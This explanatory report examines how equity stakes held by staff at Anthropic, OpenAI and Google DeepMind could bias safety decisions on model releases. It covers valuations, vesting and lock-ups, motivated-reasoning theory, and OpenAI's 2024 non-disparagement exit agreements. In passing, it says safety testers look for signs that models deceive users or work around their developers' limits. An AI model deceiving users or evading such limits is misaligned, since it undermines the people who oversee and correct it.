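# Financial stakes of AI safety staff in their employers' valuations

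## How AI companies pay their staff in shares, and how much the shares are worth

Companies that build the most capable AI models pay their employees partly in salary and partly in equity, or ownership in the company. At some of them, the equity is now worth many times the salary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a price that made a large part of its staff millionaires. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also granted its staff large amounts of equity. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, gives its staff stock in its parent company, Alphabet.

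Employees who judge whether a new model is safe enough to release receive shares as part of their pay, like other staff. If they delay or block a model, the company may lose revenue and investors' confidence, and their own shares may lose value. This gives them a conflict of interest, but no study appears to have tested directly whether it changes what they conclude or what they are willing to say. The size of their stake is at least partly on record.

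### Safety staff and their decisions

The term "safety staff" covers employees who test models for danger, write risk reports, or advise or decide on training and release. Testers try to get a model to help build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for signs that it deceives users or works around its developers' limits. Colleagues build safeguards against the dangers the tests find and write the reports that companies publish with new models.

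Few safety staff can stop a release alone. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive made the decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. Safety staff also influence releases through smaller choices that outsiders rarely see, such as how many weeks of testing to request or whether to treat an ambiguous result as a warning.

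### Forms of equity and when staff can sell

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies normally set this at the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. If the share rises, the holder can buy at the old price and keep the difference. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. At the listing price of $83, the gain was $81.70 per option, or about $1.14 billion in total before tax.

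Options granted late in a company's rise are worth less than earlier ones, and their value changes by a larger percentage when the share price moves. For example, a hypothetical option with an exercise price of $60 carries a gain of $23 when the share price is $83. If the share price rises 17%, to about $97, the gain increases by roughly 60%, to $37. A 28% fall from $83 would eliminate the gain.

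A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share for free at a later date. It has value as long as the share does. Growing companies often switch from options to restricted stock units once high exercise prices have made options less attractive.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 its business arm capped the profits that investors could take. For years, OpenAI gave staff its own alternative to shares, called "profit participation units", which were contractual claims on part of the company's future profits. Staff could sell the units to investors at prices tied to the company's valuation, so in practice the units worked much like stock. OpenAI switched to ordinary stock in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose.

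Employees' equity vests, or becomes their own, after a set time at the company, commonly in instalments over four years. Someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. Private companies often also require a stock market listing or a sale of the company before restricted stock units vest. In those cases, even a long-serving employee receives no shares from the units until one of these events happens, and so has a financial stake in it going ahead.

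Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Staff usually sell them through a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, how much each person may sell and who may take part. OpenAI's power to exclude former staff from these sales became one of the grievances in the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements.

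A listing lets shareholders sell on a public market, though usually not all at the same time. Under a lock-up, insiders may not sell for a period after the listing, or may sell only part of what they hold. US securities rules add further delays. According to *shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model prospectus text, holders of shares issued under Rule 701, an exemption for employee pay, must wait until 90 days after the date of the prospectus to sell them. A company can register other staff shares for sale on Form S-8, which takes effect as soon as the company files it.

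### Anthropic's rise to a $1.5 trillion listing

Investors value a private company each time it raises money. Companies usually announce the "post-money" value, which includes the cash just raised. Subtracting that cash gives the "pre-money" value, which is what investors thought the existing shares were worth.

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic funding round | $183 billion |
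| October 2025 | OpenAI share sale by staff | $500 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic funding round | $380 billion ($350 billion pre-money) |
| March 2026 | OpenAI funding round | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic funding round | $965 billion ($900 billion pre-money) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic listing at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic (2026) set the listing price at $83 a share on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The $1.5 trillion valuation at that price is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning that it includes shares that would exist only if holders of options and similar claims converted them. About 13.4 billion shares existed after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and at $83 those were worth about $1.1 trillion.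 The two ways of counting explain why Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued the company at only $1.27 trillion at the end of its first trading day, after the shares had risen 17%, while other reporters had put it at $1.5 trillion at the listing price.

Between September 2025 and the listing, Anthropic's valuation grew about eightfold. The share price grew less, because each round created new shares and part of the growth in valuation was cash from investors. Comparing each round's pre-money value with the previous round's post-money value excludes that cash. At the listing, Anthropic sold about $105 billion of new shares, including a parallel private sale to business partners but excluding the extra shares its banks later took up. By this method, the share price rose at most about six-and-a-half-fold in fourteen months. The increase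 was probably somewhat smaller, because the company also issued shares to staff and others between rounds.

In early 2026 Anthropic arranged a tender offer at a valuation of $350 billion, and staff sold less than investors wanted to buy. By the same calculation, a share sold in that offer would have been worth up to 3.4 times as much at the listing price. Part of the staff's exposure was therefore voluntary, since they could have sold more shares at a known price. Their reasons for keeping them could have included tax, plans to donate the shares later or confidence in the company, but the low turnout doesn't show which of these mattered.

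Anthropic's listing gave staff another, limited chance to sell shares. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company had worked on a plan to let existing holders sell in the offering itself, while considering longer lock-ups than usual. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that existing holders had supplied only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares sold, or about 2%.

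Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees other than the seven co-founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and may sell up to another 35% once Anthropic has published its results for 2026. The rest can be sold in stages. According to MarketWatch's summary of the final prospectus, the first-day allowance was 315 million shares, covering non-founder directors and officers as well as current and former staff and consultants. Further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares are released on four dates between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027, and 1.7 billion more on the second full trading day after the annual results. Later releases come roughly every two weeks after each earnings report until no shares remain locked. These later blocks include stock held by outside investors and business partners,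 not just staff.

A safety employee who wanted to end the conflict of interest therefore could not have sold all their shares at the listing. Someone who sold the full first-day allowance kept nine-tenths of their stock, and will still hold more than half of it if they also sell the next 35%. The number of employees who sold on the first day is unknown. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the sellers cannot be identified from the trading volume.

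Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, also describes a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock lets them vote on certain limited matters but carries no economic rights, so it doesn't add to their wealth. The trustees who can elect a majority of the board are meant to have no financial stake.

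### How much Anthropic's employees hold

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Fore reported that they held an estimated $232 billion at the listing price, a mean of about $44 million each. The shares closed their first day of trading up 17% at $97.17, which added about $7.4 million to the mean holding. The next day the price fell to $88.30, which erased about $4.7 million of that gain. No safety decision caused either movement, but they show roughly how much an ordinary day's trading can add to or take from an employee's holding.

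The $232 billion is an estimate, but the company's own figures give nearly the same total. Cameron found in the registration documents that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options carried a gain of about $144 billion and the other awards were worth about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion. A rougher check uses the first-day selling allowance. If 315 million shares were 10% of what eligible people held, they held about 3.15 billion shares in all, which is close to the number of options and awards in the filing, though the eligible group was wider.

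If the estimate does rest on those counts, it probably includes unvested awards, which an employee would lose by leaving. It would also leave out shares that staff had already bought by exercising their options. That would make it a better guide to what employees stand to gain by staying than to how much cash they could have got that week.

The mean is also a poor guide to what the typical employee holds, because a minority who joined early hold most of the stock. Early options cost very little, and 凤凰网 gives an average exercise price of $0.52 for those still outstanding at the end of 2023. Someone who joined in June 2026, after the company's valuation had reached $965 billion, might have received stock then worth $1 million. By the listing it could have grown to about $1.4 million, a good return in five months but far smaller than the gains of the first hires.

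*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites a Reuters report of an estimate by Hill, a private-markets investment firm, that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million each. Cameron reports that Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. If both estimates are right and all these people still work at Anthropic, the other 2,500 of its 5,300 employees hold less than $25 billion between them, and the top 2,800 hold nearly nine-tenths of the $232 billion. The median employee would then have a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean.

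Other estimates are lower. The research firm Sacra, also cited in 凤凰网's account of the Reuters report, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more before tax, counting only vested equity and assuming a valuation of $1.35 trillion. That would put the median vested holding at around $1 million or below. Sacra's estimate is lower partly because it leaves out unvested awards. But the same figure of 2,800 is also attributed to a different firm, with a threshold ten times higher, so a reporter may have mixed up the two estimates. Reuters could not verify any of the models, and Anthropic has not published how its equity is divided among its staff. The evidence supports only a rough range for a typical holding, from $1 million to a little over $10 million.

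The largest totals in the press are even less useful because they include the co-founders. Fore's later article put the combined wealth of employees and founders at about $433 billion at the first day's closing price. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so well over a third of that sum belongs to them. Fore's later article also gives a total of $350 billion at a share price of around $88, but the $433 billion figure implies about $392 billion at that price.

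Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, also told Reuters that someone who started early in a junior post may end up with more than an executive who joined shortly before the listing. The same must be true of safety staff, so seniority is a poor guide to who has the most to lose. A tester who joined in 2022, for example, could have far more money tied to the share price than a recently hired manager who signs off on the tester's report.

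### OpenAI

OpenAI's shares had no public market when Anthropic listed, so OpenAI's staff have depended on tender offers to sell theirs. In October 2025, in the company's largest tender offer up to then, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but many people who could have sold kept their shares, as also happened at Anthropic a few months later. A funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which made the shares they had kept worth more.

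The total value of OpenAI employees' holdings is less clear than at Anthropic because there is no public filing. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of financial data that OpenAI had given to investors, which put stock pay that year at an average of about $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of about 4,000. This is not comparable with Anthropic's $44 million, because it measures one year's cost of stock pay, while the Anthropic figure is the value of everything staff have accumulated, after a steep rise in the share price. Like the Anthropic figure, it is a mean, so a few very large packages for sought-after researchers would raise it without changing what most people receive.

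OpenAI's employees have no regular way to sell their shares between tender offers, a difficulty that the listing has eased for Anthropic's employees. An OpenAI employee who decided that owning the stock was incompatible with judging the company's models would have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or give the stock up.

### Google DeepMind and other labs inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's staff receive stock in Alphabet rather than in DeepMind. Alphabet has long been publicly traded, so staff can reduce their conflict of interest by selling soon after their stock vests, within the limits on insider trading, and investing the money elsewhere. The conflict is also smaller because Alphabet's share price depends only partly on the success of any one AI model. The company earns most of its revenue from advertising and also has a large cloud computing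 business.

A hypothetical case shows the size of the second effect. Two employees at different companies each hold $5 million of stock, and each can delay a model. The first company's whole business is models, and the delay lowers its value by 10%, so the employee loses $500,000. At the second company, models make up a fifth of the parent's value. The same 10% loss to the AI business lowers the parent's share price by 2%, so the employee loses $100,000 and still has a conflict of interest, but a much smaller one.

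Diversification protects less than this suggests if investors think the rest of the business depends on AI. In February 2023, Google's promotional material for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, a fall of nearly 8%. The chatbot earned almost nothing at the time, so investors were presumably worried about Google's search business, which a rival's better chatbot might threaten. A DeepMind employee who delays an important model today could cause similar worry.

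Alphabet shareholders also indirectly own a small stake in a competitor, Anthropic. Google was one of seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in the private sale alongside the listing, according to Anthropic's closing announcement. News that hurt Gemini and helped Claude would tend to lower the value of a DeepMind employee's Alphabet shares through Google's own business and raise it through the Anthropic stake, though the first effect would almost certainly be larger.

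Researchers at Meta, like those at DeepMind, hold stock in a company that earns its revenue mainly from advertising. The conflict of interest is greatest at Anthropic and OpenAI, because nearly everything they sell depends on their models.

### Figures for safety staff alone

No company has published how much equity its safety staff hold as a group, and no outside estimate separates them from other employees. Applying the company-wide mean to them would be a guess. Safety staff who joined Anthropic in its first years may well hold more than the average employee, while recent recruits to a growing testing team may well hold much less.

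Job advertisements give limited evidence about equity pay. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, who oversees its testing for severe risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus an unstated amount of equity. A 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative post, cited by 凤凰网, offered $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as an important part of total pay. Both companies have therefore offered equity as a regular part of pay, in a senior safety post as well as in jobs with no say over models.

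A share value is available for one person with a formal safety role, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In October 2024 the company made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval its policy then required. Kaplan's shares, about 240 million of them, were worth $19.9 billion at the listing price and gained about $3.4 billion on the first day of trading. Like the other founders, Kaplan has pledged to give away 80% of the stock, so it is hard to say how much of the $3.4 billion is personal gain.

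## Why shares could bias a safety judgment, and why they might not

A tester who owns shares in an AI company could understate a danger on purpose, fail to see it, or see it and say nothing. Shares may also affect who applies for the testing job and who stays in it. Critics often call all of this "bias", but the causes differ, and a company that dealt with one could leave the others in place.

| Effect | What the person privately believes | Where it should be strongest |
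|---|---|---|
| Deliberate self-interest | The model is dangerous, though the person reports otherwise | Among people with large holdings and real power over the decision |
| Motivated reasoning (weighing evidence, often unawares, to support a welcome conclusion) | The model is safe | Where test results are ambiguous |
| Silence | The model is dangerous, but the person keeps quiet | Where speaking up could cost someone their shares or their colleagues' goodwill |
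| Selection | Much what the person believed before joining | Where worried people turn the job down or leave |

An anonymous survey could help distinguish staff who lie or keep quiet about their worries from staff who have talked themselves into confidence. The first group would sound more worried in the survey than in their signed reports, while the second would give the same answer in both. If the main cause were selection, meaning that staff already held their views when they arrived, taking shares away from current staff would change little.

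Anthropic's staff kept shares that they could have sold in the early 2026 tender offer. People who secretly expected a disaster would want to sell before the news came out, so keeping the shares fits sincere confidence better than hidden fear. But most of those staff had no safety role, and they could have been confident in the share price without believing that the models were safe.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

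In a simple model of deliberate self-interest, the expected personal cost of giving a warning is the value of the person's holding, times the percentage fall in the company's value if it heeds the warning, times the chance that the warning changes the decision.

Suppose a tester holds $44 million of stock, the estimated mean at Anthropic's listing price. Suppose also that the tester's warning has a 25% chance of causing a delay, and that a delay would lower the company's value by 2%. The tester would lose $880,000 if the company delayed, so the expected cost of giving the warning is $220,000. The 25% and 2% are illustrative assumptions.

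That is a large sum compared with most salaries but only 0.5% of the tester's holding. With a $1 million holding, the expected loss would be $5,000. Someone with co-founder Jared Kaplan's $19.9 billion stake and the power to block a release alone would lose $398 million from a 2% fall, or about $80 million excluding the stock that Kaplan has pledged to give away. If deliberate self-interest is a problem, it should therefore be worst among founders and executives and mildest among junior testers.

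The formula includes only the tester's own money. A 2% fall would also cost Anthropic's employees about $4.6 billion in total. A tester who cared little about losing $880,000 might still not want to cost 5,300 colleagues the same amount each, on average. Even a tester who owned no shares could therefore stay quiet to protect colleagues' shares.

Owning shares does not always keep employees silent, though. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still an employee and presumably a shareholder. The case shows that a senior researcher could say this in public, but not how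 many others agreed but kept quiet.

### Why people might believe what suits their shares

By the cost formula, a tester with no chance of changing a decision loses nothing by judging it honestly. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, gives a reason why such a tester might misjudge it anyway. His economic model describes a group working on a joint project, in which each member eventually receives:

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

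Here θ is the project's value, which is high if things are going well and low, or even negative, if they are not, and α is the weight of a member's own effort in the result. Early on, everyone sees the same good or bad news about θ. If the news is bad, a member can accept it and stop working on the project, or push it out of mind and carry on.

Members care about the final result, but they also enjoy looking forward to a good one. Denial lets them keep that enjoyment for a while, but they waste effort, and their mistaken work can reduce their own payoff. When α is close to zero, that reduction almost disappears, while the comfort of believing in the project remains. A person with little influence therefore has less reason to lie about a danger but also loses less by deceiving themselves.

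Denial can also spread among colleagues. If a project is harmful when conditions are bad, colleagues who ignore the warning signs make everyone's prospects worse. The truth becomes more painful to face, so each member has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If colleagues' optimism is useful even when conditions are bad, as in a sports team, their denial makes the truth less painful and gives each member less reason to ignore it.

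He derives a condition under which the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q) × (θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α) × (−θ<sub>L</sub>)

Here q is the probability of good news, and θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are the project's values after good and bad news. If a project has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, the left side of the condition is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5, and the right side is 5 × (1 − α). The condition holds once others' efforts carry more than 30% of the weight in each person's result, although members must also value hope to the right degree. For a typical employee with most of their wealth in the stock of a company of 5,300 people, that weight would be close to 100%.

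Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in enterprises built on new and complex technology, with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster. The risk is greater when members cannot easily exit, for example because they hold investments that are hard to sell. An AI company whose staff hold unvested or locked-up shares fits this description fairly well. In his model, beliefs also pass down from leaders to employees, because a leader's mistakes hurt employees more than employees' mistakes hurt the leader. If so, the founders' response to bad news may affect safety judgments more than any one tester's shares do.

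In the model, a group in denial may also refuse to hear bad news, or punish whoever brings it, even though its members would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissent. Bénabou sees this as a reason to set up whistleblower protections before anyone needs them.

All this is theory, and Bénabou noted that no one had yet formally studied motivated reasoning at the level of a whole firm. He does cite suggestive evidence from the US housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, which suggests that the managers did not privately expect a crash.

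The theory fits some AI dangers better than others. In the main model, people deny news that is bad for themselves. A danger that harmed only strangers and never hurt the company would not threaten staff's hopes for their shares. Staff might still avoid thinking about it because they would not like to believe that their wealth depends on putting others at risk, but the main model leaves out that motive.

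### Who joins and who stays

Shares could change a company's judgment by changing who works there, even if no employee's views change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

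Anthropic's leaders seem to regard money as part of the problem. Fore (2026) wrote in August that chief executive Dario Amodei had reportedly expressed concern about AI workers putting money before mission, and that Anthropic was raising the subject in its culture interviews with candidates. Such interviews can screen out some people who care mainly about pay, but candidates can easily guess the right answer.

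Departures may have a similar effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up Anthropic equity to leave. If worried employees leave and contented ones wait for their shares to vest, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. But equity could also keep worried employees in their jobs, where they can still argue for caution.

Shares probably explain little of this. A company that grows from a small research group to thousands of employees will hire many people who do ordinary commercial jobs and hold ordinary views about AI. Someone who thinks that nobody should build such models would probably turn down a job at Anthropic even if it paid only cash.

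### Whether shares reward caution

The best argument that equity does little harm is that accidents hurt shareholders too. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes listed ways an AI agent's failure could hurt investors, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. An employee who owns shares has reason to prevent all of these.

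Shares can also make people more patient. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors with capped profits have less reason to give up value today for larger gains later, including gains from stricter safety standards. Employees who cannot sell their shares for several years have a reason to care about the company's long-term reputation.

The argument works well for accidents whose costs fall mostly on the company, but fails when most of the harm falls on others. Suppose a release would add 2%, or $30 billion, to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value and cost outsiders $10 trillion. The owners' expected loss is 1% of $750 billion, or $7.5 billion, so their expected net gain is about $22.5 billion, while outsiders have an expected loss of $100 billion.

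Limited liability explains part of the gap, because shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Even if courts ordered full compensation, a company worth $1.5 trillion could not pay $10 trillion. Its shareholders would lose the full $1.5 trillion, but a 1% chance of that loss costs them only $15 billion in expectation, half of what the release adds. The rest of the gap comes from harm the company never pays for, because victims cannot prove what caused it or have no legal claim.

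The owners would want to stop this release only if the chance of an accident exceeded about 4%. If the outsiders' losses are also counted, the release is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.3%. Between those two figures, shares reward the wrong decision. The example leaves out the value customers get from the model beyond what they pay, which could be large and would raise the 0.3% figure. It illustrates how incentives can diverge and does not show that releases are usually harmful.

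Stock options increase the divergence. If the share price halves from $83, a shareholder loses $41.50 per share, but someone with an option to buy at $60 can lose only the $23 gain. By the same reasoning, the option holder would favour the release until the chance of an accident reached about 7%. Anyone who sold before the accident would lose nothing.

The two worked examples can be combined. If the release carries a 1% chance of halving the share price, a warning that stops it also spares the tester an expected loss of 0.5%. The net fall is then 1.5% instead of 2%, and the expected cost of the warning drops from $220,000 to $165,000. On these numbers, the risk of an accident reduces the tester's financial incentive to stay silent but does not remove it.

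The gap between shareholders' interests and the public's closes when the company has to pay for the harm it causes. If an accident cost outsiders $200 billion, the company could afford to compensate them in full, and having to do so would give its owners the right incentive to prevent it. Charging the company for the expected harm before release would create the same incentive, even for a disaster too large to compensate afterwards. Employees also have their own safety to consider. Nolan notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a tester who took that literally would have far more to lose than shares. But most of the people at risk would be strangers, so the tester's self-interest would still leave out most of the harm.

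### Small influence, good intentions and other pressures

Individual shareholdings can matter even though few safety staff can decide a release alone. A test result usually passes through several people before it reaches the chief executive, and their shares give them all an incentive to play down concerns. Suppose a doubtful result has to get past five reviewers in turn, and each has a 90% chance of passing it on as a concern. The concern then reaches the chief executive 59% of the time. If each reviewer becomes slightly more relaxed and the chance falls to 80%, that figure drops to 33%.

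Many staff, especially at Anthropic, say they took the job to make AI safer, and some plan to give much of their money away. Personal wealth may matter less to those who plan to donate, but they still want the shares to rise so that they can give more. Fore reported that the founders' pledges could total over $100 billion. A 2% fall in the share price would take about $2 billion from the causes the founders support, and an employee who cared about those causes might mind that more than a personal loss of $880,000. That employee would still have a conflict of interest after giving up their own shares.

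An altruist who accepted the numbers in the release example would still oppose the release, because $100 billion of expected harm to outsiders far outweighs any gain to charity. The danger is that when nobody knows the numbers, thinking about what the money could do might make a low estimate of the risk more attractive.

Salary, status and friendships may bias safety staff more than shares do. An employee on a cash salary can still lose a prestigious job, and many AI researchers have friends and partners in the same industry. This is plausible, and it limits how much a change in pay could reduce bias. But shares could still add to the bias, and some of the pressure from colleagues exists because they own shares too. Staff who say they never think about their equity may well be telling the truth, but it could still bias them, because people often don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

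Some unsafe decisions don't come from conflicts of interest. Weiss separates conflict problems, in which managers put other goals ahead of safety, from competence problems, in which they fail to spot a danger. Outsiders with no financial stake may have less of a conflict but also know less about the product. An overseer paid only in cash could miss a danger that an engineer with shares would recognise.

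### Staff as a source of commercial pressure

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, focuses on the power of employees as a group rather than on individual judgments. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually abandon their social aims. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping those aims. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. Boards that fear such a bid drop the aims themselves.

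OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from this sort of pressure, OpenAI by putting a nonprofit board in charge and Anthropic by giving trustees the power to elect a majority of its directors. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong group. Both companies gave equity to employees and to the large technology firms that supplied their computing power. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want higher profits, as investors do, but can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power. Large shareholdings make a risky strategy more attractive to employees, who would tend to prefer a stable employer if they were paid only a salary.

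The chapter's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal soon left. The employees had stood to lose a lot of money, because during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of staff shares, and some were considering valuing their own OpenAI equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

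These events fit the theory but can't establish the motive, and the chapter describes its own account as speculative. Employees may also have trusted Altman, resented a board that had explained little, or feared for the company's survival. The threat came from the workforce as a whole, so it reveals little about how safety staff judge a model. But it shows that employees can defeat a board that has formal control and no duty to make a profit.

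The chapter considers tying equity to safety, so that staff would receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. It says this would be difficult because safety is hard to measure, which gives great power to whoever measures it, and because some dangers may appear only long after a typical three-year award has paid out. It favours having an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, measure safety.

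The chapter says that startups pay in equity because they lack cash, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its listing. The trust is also less independent of the staff than the chapter assumed, if Mowshowitz is right that the registration statement allows the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule it.

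## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a contract that permanently barred them from criticising the company. The contract also barred them from telling most people what was in it. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism within a week of the first press report and said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. The dispute is unusually well documented because former employees passed the contracts to a journalist, who published several.

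### OpenAI's power over vested units

OpenAI's staff then held profit participation units, which the company used instead of shares until 2025. They held these through Aestas, a group of companies that OpenAI had set up to manage employee equity. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the main rules. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a "general release", which normally means giving up the right to sue over anything that has already happened. Anyone who missed the deadline lost all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and had to return any payouts received since then.

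Employers often ask leavers to sign a release in return for severance pay, which they would not otherwise get. OpenAI offered its leavers only the equity they had already earned. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could choose the wording long after an employee had joined. New employees who read the 60-day rule would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

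OpenAI had other ways to control vested units. It could buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". It could choose who sold in a tender offer, how many units they sold and at what price. Nobody could transfer units in any other way without its consent. It could also expel a member of Aestas, and then cut that person's units to zero, if it judged in good faith that their continued membership was "materially adverse" to its interests. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have expelled someone who had already resigned, because its exit letter ended a leaver's membership on their last day.

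### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day rule in its exit letter to departing staff, but the release that came with the letter became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Vox reviewed two cases in which departing employees faced this shorter deadline. When one asked for another week to study the documents, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. When the other asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

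Employees who signed gave up many legal claims, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing, and promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. A true statement can be disparaging, though it normally can't be defamatory, so an accurate account of rushed safety testing could have broken the contract. The ban also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders. Read literally, it may have covered criticism of Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in the company.

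Another clause required employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family, but were liable if any of those people told someone else. Piper (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the first of two reports for Vox, that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. But the 2024 release bans disclosure of "the terms" and does not mention the agreement's existence. In practice the difference was small, because anyone who explained that they were not allowed to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed a term.

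The secrecy made the ban on criticising OpenAI more misleading, because outsiders who did not know about it could take former employees' silence as approval instead of discounting it. This mattered most when former employees moved into jobs in AI policy or in testing models for danger, where people might rely on their opinion of OpenAI.

The release still allowed employees to give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use their rights under US labour law, which protects workers who act together over their working conditions. They had no similar freedom to warn journalists, independent researchers or the public.

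If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the employee's equity and its own legal fees. Most disputes had to go to private arbitration, where the losing side would normally pay the winner's costs. A former employee who thought a court would find the ban unenforceable would still have had to risk a large legal bill to challenge it.

This threat could deter people far more than the prospect of bad news lowering the value of their equity. In the earlier example, the tester's expected loss from giving a warning was 0.5% of their holding. A former employee who could lose the whole holding would face the same expected loss if the chance of losing it were only 0.5%, and 20 times as much if the chance were 10%.

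### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. According to Piper, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

On the online forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c proposed raising money to compensate Kokotajlo. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that he had given up about $85 for every $15 the family still had.

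He told the forum that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. Refusing the exit contract preserved that freedom, but an agreement he had signed when he joined still required him to keep the company's secrets.

When Kokotajlo decided not to sign the exit agreement, he expected to lose his vested equity, and Piper reported that he had to surrender it. OpenAI later told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units, whether or not they had signed, so he seems to have kept his.

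Jacob Coxon's loss on leaving Anthropic came from ordinary vesting rules. Coxon had worked there for four months, and Mills reported that its stock starts to vest only after six months. Kokotajlo's OpenAI units had already vested, but the company put them at risk by demanding a further promise.

### What OpenAI's executives knew

Piper's first report appeared on May 17, 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a policy change. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

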